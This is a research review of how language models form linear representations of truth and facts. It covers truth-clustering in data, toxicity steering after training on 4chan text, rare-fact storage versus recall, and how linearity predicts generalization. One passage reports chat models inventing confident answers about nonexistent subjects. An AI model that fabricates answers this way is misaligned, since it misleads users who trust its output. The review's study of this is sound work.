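Probes can often separate true statements from false ones along a single direction, even when the statements cover different subjects. Nobody labels the sentences in pretraining data as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a model would form such a direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that it forms because true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. For instance, a page that includes the claim that the Moon landing was a hoax may also include the claim that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first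 claim as false can better predict the second.

As evidence that falsehoods cluster, the researchers used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event took place. Two events from the same article were about twice as likely as chance would predict to both be judged certain not to have happened. This evidence is rather indirect, because a correct report that an event didn't happen is a true statement.

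The main experiment uses invented data. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. Both attributes are correct in a true example, and both are random in a false one. If ρ is the share of true examples and there are very many attributes, knowing whether an example is true improves the prediction of its last token by an average of

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

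Learning whether an example is true provides an average of 1 bit of information if half of the examples are true and only 0.08 bits if 99 percent are, so a model gains much less from tracking truth when falsehoods are rare.

A small transformer trained on data that was 99 percent true memorized the correct attributes within 1,000 batches. A linear probe could not separate true examples from false ones until about 7,500 batches, when the model had processed around a million examples, so the model learned the facts long before it represented truth linearly. Making false examples rarer delayed the linear representation. It still formed when 99.9 percent of the examples were true, but not when all of them were.

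It forms in two steps. First, the model combines the attribute it has memorized for the subject with the attribute in the text, giving them opposite signs. They cancel if they match, leaving a short vector, and otherwise leave a long one whose direction depends on the particular fact. The true examples therefore lie in the middle of the false ones, and no flat boundary can separate them. Layer normalization then rescales every vector to the same length, which makes them separable. Suppose that each hidden state also has a constant component of 1, and that the mismatch has length 0 for true examples and 2 for false ones. After rescaling to length 1, the constant component is 1 for true examples and 1/√5, or about 0.45, for false ones, so a probe can separate them with a threshold on that component.

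Ravfogel and colleagues found the same order of events when they trained small transformers on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. They trained each model on a single relation, so the results don't show whether one direction would work for several relations.

In Llama 3 8B, a much larger pretrained model, the correct answer to a question was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a steering vector for truth tended to make the correct answer more likely again. These results show that Llama's predictions depend on the truth of earlier sentences and that its truth direction affects the output, but not that clustering in the pretraining data produced the direction.

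Even in the small models, it is unclear whether the clustering was necessary. In the experiments, the two statements were always both true or both false, so there was no comparison with data containing just as many falsehoods scattered at random. In a simpler version of the model with fixed attention, the direction formed even when every example was true.

### More data for a rare concept

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a rare concept becomes easier to steer when a model has more data about it. They started from the idea that, under superposition, steering along one feature's direction also affects the features that overlap with it. They define the entanglement of feature i as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

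E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i,

where v_i is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. For example, three lines in a plane can be 60 degrees apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are only 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two 0.94. One feature can therefore become easier to isolate at the expense of others. With N features in M dimensions, the most entangled feature must score at least

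√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

The researchers trained a toy transformer on sequences from three Markov chains, each with its own rule for choosing the next symbol from the current one. All three chains cycled through the same four symbols, so the model had to fit 12 features, one for each chain and starting symbol, into four dimensions. The formula gives a minimum of 0.43 for this case, but the trained models typically reached about 0.8.

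The researchers made one chain rarer than the others in the training data and varied how rare it was. When it was very rare, its features were more entangled than those of the other chains. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other chains. We would expect this if features share limited space and rare ones get less of it.

However, Li and colleagues took the feature directions from the weights of linear probes, so a change of units in the hidden states would alter the measured entanglement without changing what the model does.

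### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li and colleagues then tried the same idea on a language model, with toxicity as the rare concept. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, plus enough text from the anonymous forum 4chan to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the data. This raised the total from 20.1 to as much as 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

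To measure how linearly the models represented toxicity, the researchers used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about 13 groups of people. They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head, the unit that carries out attention within a layer. The probes' average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan data than in the model trained only on clean text. The difference is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with unusually high probe accuracy, and those heads are the most useful for steering.

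The researchers steered each model away from toxicity by shifting the output of its 30 most accurate heads along the direction the probes had found. They then gave the models prompts from ToxiGen and another dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the toxicity of the generated text from 0 to 100. To check for side effects, they measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises as its predictions get worse.

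| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
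| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic. With weak steering, its toxicity on ToxiGen fell to 16, compared with 36 for the clean model, at almost the same loss.

The toxicity of the steered models fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10 percent, then increased, although it stayed below that of the steered clean model. The best share depended on the method. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.9 for the clean model, 27.5 at 10 percent 4chan, 26.9 at 15 percent and 29.3 at 20 percent. With ordinary finetuning on example answers, toxicity never fell by more than two points.

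### Did a clearer representation make steering easier?

Li and colleagues conclude that training on toxic data gives a model a less entangled representation of toxicity, which makes toxicity easier to remove. Their steering results are striking, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker.

Adding 4chan data changes the frequency of many concepts at once, because it contains slang, insults, political arguments, the style of forum conversation, and probably many mentions of the groups that ToxiGen covers. A probe might become more accurate because the model represents particular words better. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well just by memorizing word identities, which is why some researchers also test probes on random labels. Li and colleagues do not describe such a test. Adding the same amount of polite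 forum text to another model's training data would help separate the effects of toxicity and style.

The 25 percent model also processed 28 percent more text than the clean one. The researchers compared models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after equal amounts of training and found little difference. They report no such comparison for the probes.

The paper also compares probe accuracy only at 0 and 25 percent, although steering worked best at 10 percent. Probe accuracy can't explain why steering gets worse after 10 percent if it keeps rising up to 25 percent, but it would be a much better explanation if it also peaks at 10 percent. The statistical test doesn't show how reliable the difference is either, because it compares heads within models, and another training run might have given a different average.

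The side effects of steering are the most direct test of the explanation. If the toxicity direction overlaps less with other features in the 4chan model, steering along it should do less damage. But steering raised the loss more in the 4chan model than in the clean one, by 0.23 against 0.12 at medium strength and 0.61 against 0.28 at high strength. The same setting may have changed the 4chan model more, so it is fairer to compare cases with a similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gave 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8 against 20) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14 against 13).

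Li and colleagues also did not measure entanglement in OLMo-1B. They linked frequency to entanglement only in the toy model, so their results don't show whether a change in entanglement explains why training on 4chan text made OLMo-1B easier to steer.

### Designing a decisive experiment

None of these experiments changed how often particular subjects and objects appeared together and then measured how linearly a model represented the relation. Invented facts would make this possible, because a researcher can control every mention of them.

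Suppose a researcher invents 80 relations, each with 50 subjects and ten possible answers, and mixes sentences about them into ordinary text. The researcher randomly assigns each relation a joint count, so that each of its subjects appears with its answer 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times. This range includes the threshold of about 4,400 that Merullo and colleagues found for OLMo-1B. At each level, half of the relations use a single sentence pattern and half use many.

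Every subject should appear 10,000 times in total, whatever its joint count, and all answers should appear equally often. Sentences that mention only a subject or only an answer can make up the difference, as long as the missing partner never appears in the same training sequence. The mentions should also be spread evenly over training, so that the model doesn't see some relations earlier than others. At 20 tokens per sentence, the invented text would come to about 1.4 billion tokens, or 7 percent of the 20 billion that Li and colleagues used for their clean model. They trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 GPUs, so repeating the experiment several times is realistic. Each repetition should assign the joint counts afresh, so that a relation that is common in one model is rare in another and the peculiarities of single relations average out.

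The researcher would measure accuracy, faithfulness and causality for every relation, along with how much each edit disturbs the model's answers to other questions about the same subject. Looking only at facts the model gets right would be a mistake, because with ten mentions a model may learn only the easiest facts, and those might also be the most linear. Relations with nearly perfect accuracy at different joint counts would give the fairest comparison.

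If causality rises with the joint count even among relations with a single sentence pattern, repetition itself produces linear structure. If it rises only among relations with many patterns, variety is partly responsible. If accuracy rises but causality does not, repetition helps a model learn facts without making it represent them more linearly. Rohweder and colleagues' entity lens could then show whether repetition works by making a subject evoke its answer more strongly.

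Invented subjects lack the many related words that appear around a real country, so a low score for a rare relation might not carry over to natural text. To test this, the researcher could make some of the rare relations share many related words with frequent ones, such as rivers, languages and neighbouring countries for an invented capital. If those relations become linear after only ten joint mentions, shared related words can make up for a low joint count.

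## Are rare facts missing from a model, or stored and hard to recall?

When a model gets an obscure fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it for that particular question. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened. The distinction matters for linear structure because a model can't represent a fact linearly if it never stored that fact.

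Early studies mostly treated rare facts as missing. More recent work suggests that leading models store many more facts than they can recall on demand, at least when the facts come from Wikipedia.

### How rarity came to look like a shortage of capacity

Some early evidence came from arithmetic. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-J on multiplying numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and counted how often the first number in each problem appears in The Pile. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 36 percent of the answers right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the rarest tenth. For addition, the gap was 17 points.

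Difficulty may explain part of this, since common numbers are often small or round. But accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 24 and 23, which are about equally hard to multiply. And the model did badly on the "rare" numbers even though they appeared millions of times in the training data.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) took quiz questions, such as which city Dante was born in, and used entity-linking software to count the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of the questions with ten such documents and more than 55 percent of those with 10,000. The rare questions weren't simply harder, since people given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

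The researchers also read one matching document for each of 300 questions. Only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant. This suggests that a document that mentions both entities often doesn't state the fact connecting them.

They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on C4 and once on C4 without the documents that matched 100 questions at each level of frequency, which removed about 30 percent of the data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many matching documents, which is good evidence that those documents had taught the model the answers. Accuracy hardly changed on questions with few matching documents, because both models did badly on them. We would expect that result whether the first model had never stored those facts or had stored them and couldn't recall them.

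The best-known result was a forecast. On questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the model's size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and calculated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people. (Their introduction gives one quadrillion, which is a thousand times fewer.)

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, were more pessimistic about the benefits of larger models. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions covering 16 Wikidata relations, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15 percent, one with 20 billion scored 16 percent, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 scored 19 percent. Some correct answers were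 probably guesses, since a model can often infer a person's nationality from their name. Both groups recommended giving models relevant documents, which helped most with rare facts.

### What became of the forecast?

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy again rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, and size explained 91 percent of the variation. At a given size, newer models did no better than older ones, although newer small models have improved a great deal at reasoning. Some of the hardest questions were about computer scientists whose work has 10 to 50 citations. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name such a person's field and one true detail of their work.

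Frequency also still matters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The broadest topics had millions of published works and the narrowest fewer than 50. An automated checker scored how much of each reference was real. For 16 models of known size, the scores followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

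where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the same function that word2vec uses to turn a score into a probability. The formula accounted for 60 percent of the variation.

Near the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in model size raised quality, scored from 0 to 1, by about 0.22 in three of the four model families, while a tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic raised it by about 0.08. A model would therefore need to be roughly 2.3 times as large to do as well on a topic with a tenth as many works. Smith and colleagues suggest that repetition strengthens a fact's signal while a larger network reduces interference from other facts, as we would expect from superposition. Their count of works is a loose measure of repetition, though, because a topic with more published works also has more references to remember.

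The forecast of a quintillion parameters has held up less well than the trend line it was based on. The largest model in Li's study is about 600,000 times smaller, and leading models now answer most questions about little-read Wikipedia pages. The comparison is loose because Kandpal and colleagues used different questions, and their forecast covered a single family of models that answered without reasoning first.

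### Learning and forgetting

Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 models on English Wikipedia so that they could count exposures precisely. They used three model sizes, from 170 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained for one, two, four or six passes through the text. Their index of entity mentions let them count the training passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a PopQA question, regardless of wording.

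This joint count predicted accuracy better than page views or the count for the subject or answer alone. Their models reached only 7.4 percent accuracy on PopQA overall, but 66 percent on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together. A larger model did better on facts with at least 100 joint passages but barely improved on rarer ones. Mallen and colleagues found the same pattern in much bigger models.

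Recall also varied with how the passages were worded. Among facts whose subject and answer appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, the ones the model got right had a higher share of passages that named both explicitly, instead of using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". The difference was smaller for facts with 10 to 1,000 such passages. There was no difference for facts with ten or fewer, because every passage named both. This is a correlation, but it suggests that recall doesn't depend only on the number of joint mentions.

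Gottesman and colleagues also tested the largest model every 20,000 training steps. Between tests, its answers about frequent facts were more likely to change from wrong to right, and also from right to wrong. The model forgot 5.2 percent of the facts with more than 1,000 joint passages, and learned 8 percent of those with ten or fewer. Frequent facts were forgotten more often partly because a model can only forget what it has learned. A fact counted as forgotten when the model stopped giving the right answer, so it may have been lost from the weights or may have become harder to recall.

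### A test for storage and a test for recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to try to determine whether 13 models lack rare facts or store them but have trouble recalling them. One of the facts is about Love and Money, a Scottish band formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson.

To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers give it the Wikipedia passage up to the words just before Paterson's name and ask it to continue. In a second version, they end the same passage with a direct question about the bassist. The passages have a median length of 100 words. The model answers each version eight times and passes a version if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. The researchers count the fact as encoded if the model passes either version.

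The fact counts as known only if the model passes a harder test, answering all four questions correctly without the passage. Two ask who the bassist was, in different words, and two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed with the others. The researchers asked these questions both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate thoughts before it answers. They never allowed reasoning in the encoding test, because a model might then deduce a fact it hadn't stored.

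The table shows the percentage of facts in each group for six of the models. It leaves out facts that a model failed to encode but worked out by reasoning, which make up at most 1 percent of the facts for any of these models.

| Model | Encoded, recalled at once | Encoded, recalled only with reasoning | Encoded, not recalled | Not encoded or known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
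| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, which were among the leading models at the time, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro encoded and failed to recall 26 percent of all the facts, and GPT-5 34 percent. (The paper's introduction gives this range as 25 to 33 percent.) Larger Gemma models encoded many more facts than smaller ones, but the share they encoded and couldn't recall was also larger.

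Reasoning let models trained for it recover 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they had failed to recall at first, but at most 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded. The questions don't require several steps of deduction, so Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. Reasoning also made these models' correct answers more consistent, which wouldn't happen if it only produced a wider variety of guesses.

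### Popular facts and rare ones

The researchers then compared facts from the 20 percent of pages with the most views and the 20 percent with the fewest. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3 percent of the rare ones it had encoded, a difference of 21.3 points.

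Multiplying the encoding and recall rates gives the share of all facts the model recalls immediately, which is 84 percent for popular facts and 60 percent for rare ones. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, with no change in its recall rate, the 60 percent would have risen only to 63 percent. By these definitions, nearly all of the gap comes from recall. Reasoning improved recall more for rare facts than for popular ones, narrowing the recall gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

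The three smallest Gemma models did not show this smaller encoding gap. Small models seem to lack many rare facts, so the early studies may have been right about the models they tested.

### How much depends on the definitions?

A model passes the encoding test if it gets at least one of two questions right, but it passes the knowledge test only if it gets all four right. This difference in strictness alone can make a small difference between popular and rare facts look like a failure of recall. Suppose a model passes any single question about a popular fact 90 percent of the time and any question about a rare fact 80 percent of the time, with or without the passage, and that the results are independent. It would then pass the encoding test for 99 percent of popular facts and 96 percent of rare ones, and the knowledge test for 66 percent and 41 percent. The 10-point difference on single questions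 becomes a 3-point gap in encoding and a 25-point gap in recall.

Real results aren't independent. If the two wordings of a question always succeeded or failed together, the four questions would count as two, and the recall gap in this example would be 17 points, still close to the 21 that Calderon and colleagues measured. A fairer comparison would use the same question with and without the passage.

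The definitions don't fully explain the gap between encoding and recall, however. Even on the direct questions alone, GPT-5 passed both wordings for only 83 percent of the facts it had encoded. It passed the reverse questions for 74 percent. When models only had to choose from four answers, reverse questions were about as easy as direct ones or easier, so the models evidently had some link from the bassist back to the band, even when they couldn't produce the band's name.

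The passage could also help a model guess the fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that a reader couldn't infer from the text, and the smallest Gemma model encoded only 14 percent of them, so the passages don't reveal the answers. But a large model may be much better at inferring facts from clues. Testing a model on passages about events after its training ended would show how often it guesses correctly.

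Page views are also a weak measure of how often a fact appears in training data. Gottesman and colleagues found that they predict accuracy less well than joint counts do, and a little-read page may describe a fact that many other websites repeat. Calderon and colleagues expect a more direct measure to strengthen their trends. It might well do so, but it could widen the encoding gap as well as the recall gap.

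Few of these facts are rare by the standards of the web. The researchers chose Wikipedia because models have probably read it, and they wanted facts that even small models might have encoded. This selection partly explains the encoding rate of 95 percent or more. The rate doesn't carry over to facts about a researcher with 20 citations or a local statute that appears on a single page. Large models still fail on such facts in Li's harder questions, but a wrong answer could again mean either missing knowledge or failed recall.

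### Giving the model the first token

A different kind of test supports the view that models store facts they can't recall. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave each of 16 open models the first token of the correct answer to questions it had answered wrongly. When the answer was two or more tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model.

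The hint can also help a model guess. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P could guess Paris without knowing the answer. To control for this, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer and gave each question both its own first token and its partner's. They used only cases where the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices, and compared pairs where the model had given the two tokens about equal probability. The models were more confident when continuing from the correct token in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

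A rate of 60 to 67 percent is clearly better than guessing, but the models may still have lacked many of the facts. If a model recognized the correct start in some cases and guessed in the rest, this rate would mean that it recognized a fifth to a third of the correct starts. The study compares models, languages and answer lengths, so it doesn't show whether models recognize rare facts more often than common ones.

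The effect of the hint does suggest where recall goes wrong. The hint corrected about two-thirds of the errors when the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third when that token had ranked below the top thousand. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that common ways of sampling text discard low-probability tokens. A rare answer can therefore be lost during sampling even if the model has stored it.

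### Weak storage can look like failed recall

"Missing" and "stored but hard to recall" may not be separate conditions. Suppose a model gives whichever answer has the highest score, and the best wrong answer always scores 3. The question alone gives the right answer a score of 4 for a popular fact, 2 for a rare fact, and 0 for a fact the model never read. A helpful passage adds 2 to the right answer's score. The model then gets the popular fact right with or without the passage, the rare fact right only with it (4 against 3, rather than 2 against 3), and the unread fact wrong either way. Calderon and colleagues' test would classify the rare fact as a recall failure, although it differs from the popular fact only in having a weaker link between the subject and the answer.

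Gottesman and colleagues told a model something false, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then had it complete a sentence about the capital. The model was more likely to give the false answer when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. This suggests that links between names vary in strength and that repetition strengthens them. This strength resembles what Rohweder and colleagues call salience.

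If this is right, the older and newer explanations are compatible. Few mentions and limited capacity leave a weak link to a fact, so the model needs a more helpful prompt to recall it. Developers could strengthen the link with more training text, or compensate by letting the model reason before it answers.

### In what form are the facts stored?

Completing a passage shows that a fact can affect a model's output under favourable conditions, but not that a linear map could extract the fact. OLMo-7B, for example, recalled most constellations without having a reliable linear map for them. The passage also changes the measurement, because 100 words about a band give the model far more context than the short prompt of an LRE test.

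The facts a model recalls immediately may be the ones it represents linearly. Rohweder and colleagues' results on salience point that way when we compare whole relations. Testing this for individual facts would take a different dataset from Calderon and colleagues', because an LRE needs several examples of the same relation, and they deliberately avoided facts that fit a fixed relation such as "capital of".

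PopQA would be a better starting point, since its questions fall into 16 relations and Gottesman and colleagues have published joint counts and open models for them. A researcher could add a Wikipedia passage to each question and sort the facts into those a model recalls without the passage, those it recalls only with the passage, and those it doesn't recall either way. If weak links are also less linear, a linear map fitted on the first group should often fail on the second, even within the same relation.

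## What can a model do with a linearly encoded fact that it cannot do otherwise?

A model can recall two facts equally well even if a linear map extracts only one of them. Mehri and Schütze found that this difference affects what the model can learn next. They call a fact active if the model can build new knowledge on it, and inert if the model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task.

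They give the example of a woman named Mary who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French. Even if no text states her native language, a model should guess that it is French. The guess doesn't follow logically, but it is usually right, and a model that makes many such guesses is more useful than one that only repeats what it has read.

### Teaching a model that Paris goes with crab

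To test this ability, Mehri and Schütze needed facts that no model had read but that depended on facts their model already knew. They took a known relation, such as place to continent, and replaced each answer with a random animal. Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on some of the place-animal pairs, such as Paris with "crab" and Tokyo with "zebra". The training sentences never mentioned continents. They described an imaginary novel in which every place has an animal emblem, so the model didn't have to learn anything false about the real Paris.

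Munich was not in the training sentences, so if the fine-tuned model ranks "crab" above every other animal for Munich, it has evidently used stored information that Munich and Paris have something in common. Every model reached perfect accuracy on its training places, so a wrong answer for Munich doesn't mean the model failed to learn about Paris.

A model that recalls Munich's continent could in principle get the answer in two steps, from Munich to Europe and from Europe to "crab". If fine-tuning easily taught models to do this, recalling the continent would be enough to predict success.

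Mehri and Schütze compared three measurements for each relation:

- **Generalization** is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on held-out subjects such as Munich.
- **Recall** is the original model's accuracy on the known relation, such as choosing "Europe" to complete "Paris is located in".
- **Pre-linearity** is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the continent from the original model's hidden state for "Paris".

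All three are averages over the answers, so Europe counts no more than a continent with fewer places. For Pre-linearity, the researchers first compress each hidden state to the 16 directions along which the subjects vary most. They test the probe only on subjects it wasn't trained on, and subtract the score for guessing the most frequent answer. With five possible answers, for example, guessing one answer every time would score 20 percent, so a probe with 80 percent accuracy would have a Pre-linearity of 0.6.

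### Readability predicts generalization better than recall does

Across 70 relations, Pre-linearity and Generalization had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The correlation stayed high after the researchers controlled for other properties of the relations.

| Controlled for | Lowest correlation in any model | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 | 0.92 |
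| Recall | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Number of answers | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Number of fine-tuning subjects | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Subject frequency | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| All four together | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Recall's correlation with Generalization was only 0.63 to 0.74, and it fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for Pre-linearity. The choice of animals hardly mattered, since the correlation was always between 0.91 and 0.93 when the researchers repeated the experiment on one model with labels from 13 other categories, such as artifacts and substances.

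Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the probe and the fine-tuned model learn to sort the same subjects into the same groups. But fine-tuning mostly didn't use facts that the model recalls by a more complicated route than a linear probe can read, even though it could change every weight in the model.

Each relation also had to have at least five answers, with at least five subjects per answer. This excludes some of the least linear relations, such as companies to their chief executives, so the result may not apply to them.

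### Where the wrong answers come from

The fine-tuned models' errors show whether the link also holds for individual subjects. A model that outputs "zebra", the label for Asia, when given Munich has in effect placed Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 wrong labels back into the answers they stood for and checked whether each answer was among the probe's top three or the original model's top three for that subject. When several explanations matched the same error, they split the credit equally.

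The probe's top answers matched 21.5 percent of the fine-tuned models' errors, compared with 8.8 percent when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among the subjects it got wrong. The original model's top answers matched 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling. So when the probe misplaces Munich, a fine-tuned model is more likely than chance to misplace it in the same way, even if the original model could name the right continent. Most errors, however, don't match the probe's top answers.

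### Does frequency explain the link?

Subject frequency doesn't explain the correlation. Mehri and Schütze counted how often each subject's name appears in Dolma, the public dataset used to train the first OLMo models, and averaged the logarithms of the counts for each relation. Controlling for this average barely changed the correlation. They used the same counts for all 11 models, including those whose training data is not public.

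Mehri and Schütze controlled for how often subjects appear, but not for how often answers appear or how often subjects and answers appear together. In Rohweder and colleagues' study, both of those other counts were more closely linked to linearity than subject counts were, so Mehri and Schütze ruled out the frequency measure least likely to explain their result.

Frequent joint mentions might make a relation linear, which might then help the model generalize. In that case, Pre-linearity should still predict Generalization among relations with similar joint counts. Alternatively, joint mentions might improve Pre-linearity and Generalization separately, and the link between them would then weaken or disappear after controlling for joint counts. Researchers could check this for most of the relations using OLMo 3 7B, one of the 11 models, because its training data is public. Joint counts wouldn't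 work for four relations whose answers are the study's own ranges, such as bands of population or latitude.

### Changing the representation directly

A different experiment shows that hidden states can determine how well a model generalizes even when frequency is the same. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models to give the angle between two lines, each connecting a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, all four cities came either from the Americas or from the rest of the world, while the test mixed the two groups.

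Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 percent, although the models had been almost equally good at predicting their pretraining data. Differences in frequency can't explain this range. A linear probe applied before fine-tuning helped predict which models would generalize best, but not reliably. The 10 percent of models with the best probe results included 7 of the 15 that generalized best.

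In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park used a linear map to add each city's true coordinates to the hidden states throughout training, which raised accuracy from 17 to 90 percent. Adding the coordinates of the wrong cities left it at 17 percent. They also trained two poor models to match a good model's hidden states, which raised their accuracy to 27 and 28 percent. Training them to match the good model's output probabilities instead had no such effect. These interventions are much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation across relations, although a map of cities is a simpler structure than most knowledge in a language model.

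### Linear relations also make it easier to invent an answer

Lu and colleagues asked four chat models about subjects that don't exist, such as which country a landmark called Tedoso Hall is in. The models should have declined, but one answer was the United States. Across 15 relations, the models invented answers more often when they represented the relation more linearly, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84.

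Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation lets a model easily produce a plausible answer for any name, whether or not it has learned anything about the subject. They didn't control for how common each relation is in the training data. A model may also answer questions about countries more readily because they are so common in that data.

### The same number of mentions in different words

If linear structure makes a fact more useful, it matters whether repetition alone can produce that structure. The clearest test is an earlier experiment in *Physics of Language Models*, for which Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had one sentence for each of six facts: date of birth, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and city of work. They pretrained a 124-million-parameter model on the biographies alone, fine-tuned it on questions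 about half of the people, and tested it on the other half.

The model always processed about 540 biographies per person, counting repeats, so it processed a single biography about 540 times, or each of five different versions about 108 times.

| Biographies per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
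| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same wording but different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

The model had memorized the text almost perfectly in every case. To find out where it stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes on its hidden states at several points in a biography. When each person had one biography, with the facts in a fixed order, a probe placed soon after the person's name identified the employer about 1 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A probe placed just before the employer's name was almost always right. When each person had five varied biographies, a probe placed soon after the person's name was right 99.9 percent of the time.

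The order of the sentences helps explain this. If the date of birth, birth city and university always come before the employer, the model can predict the employer from that combination without linking it to the name. If the order varies, the name is the only clue that always comes first. Even when the order was fixed, the model answered 33 percent of questions about dates of birth, which came directly after the name.

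The joint count of a person and their employer was about the same in every row of the table, but the probe's accuracy just after the name ranged from chance to nearly perfect. A high count is therefore not enough to make a fact linearly readable from the name. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the way a text presents a fact has little effect on linear structure, but these results are evidence against that, at least for a small model trained only on biographies. Variety in how texts present a fact could account for some of the apparent effect of joint counts in ordinary training data.

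### Does variety help models that have read ordinary text?

The evidence from larger models is less consistent. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted invented passages into the pretraining of OLMo-7B ten times, either word for word or as paraphrases. The exact copies raised the probability of the right answers more at first, but that gain faded faster, and the two versions ended up at a similar level.

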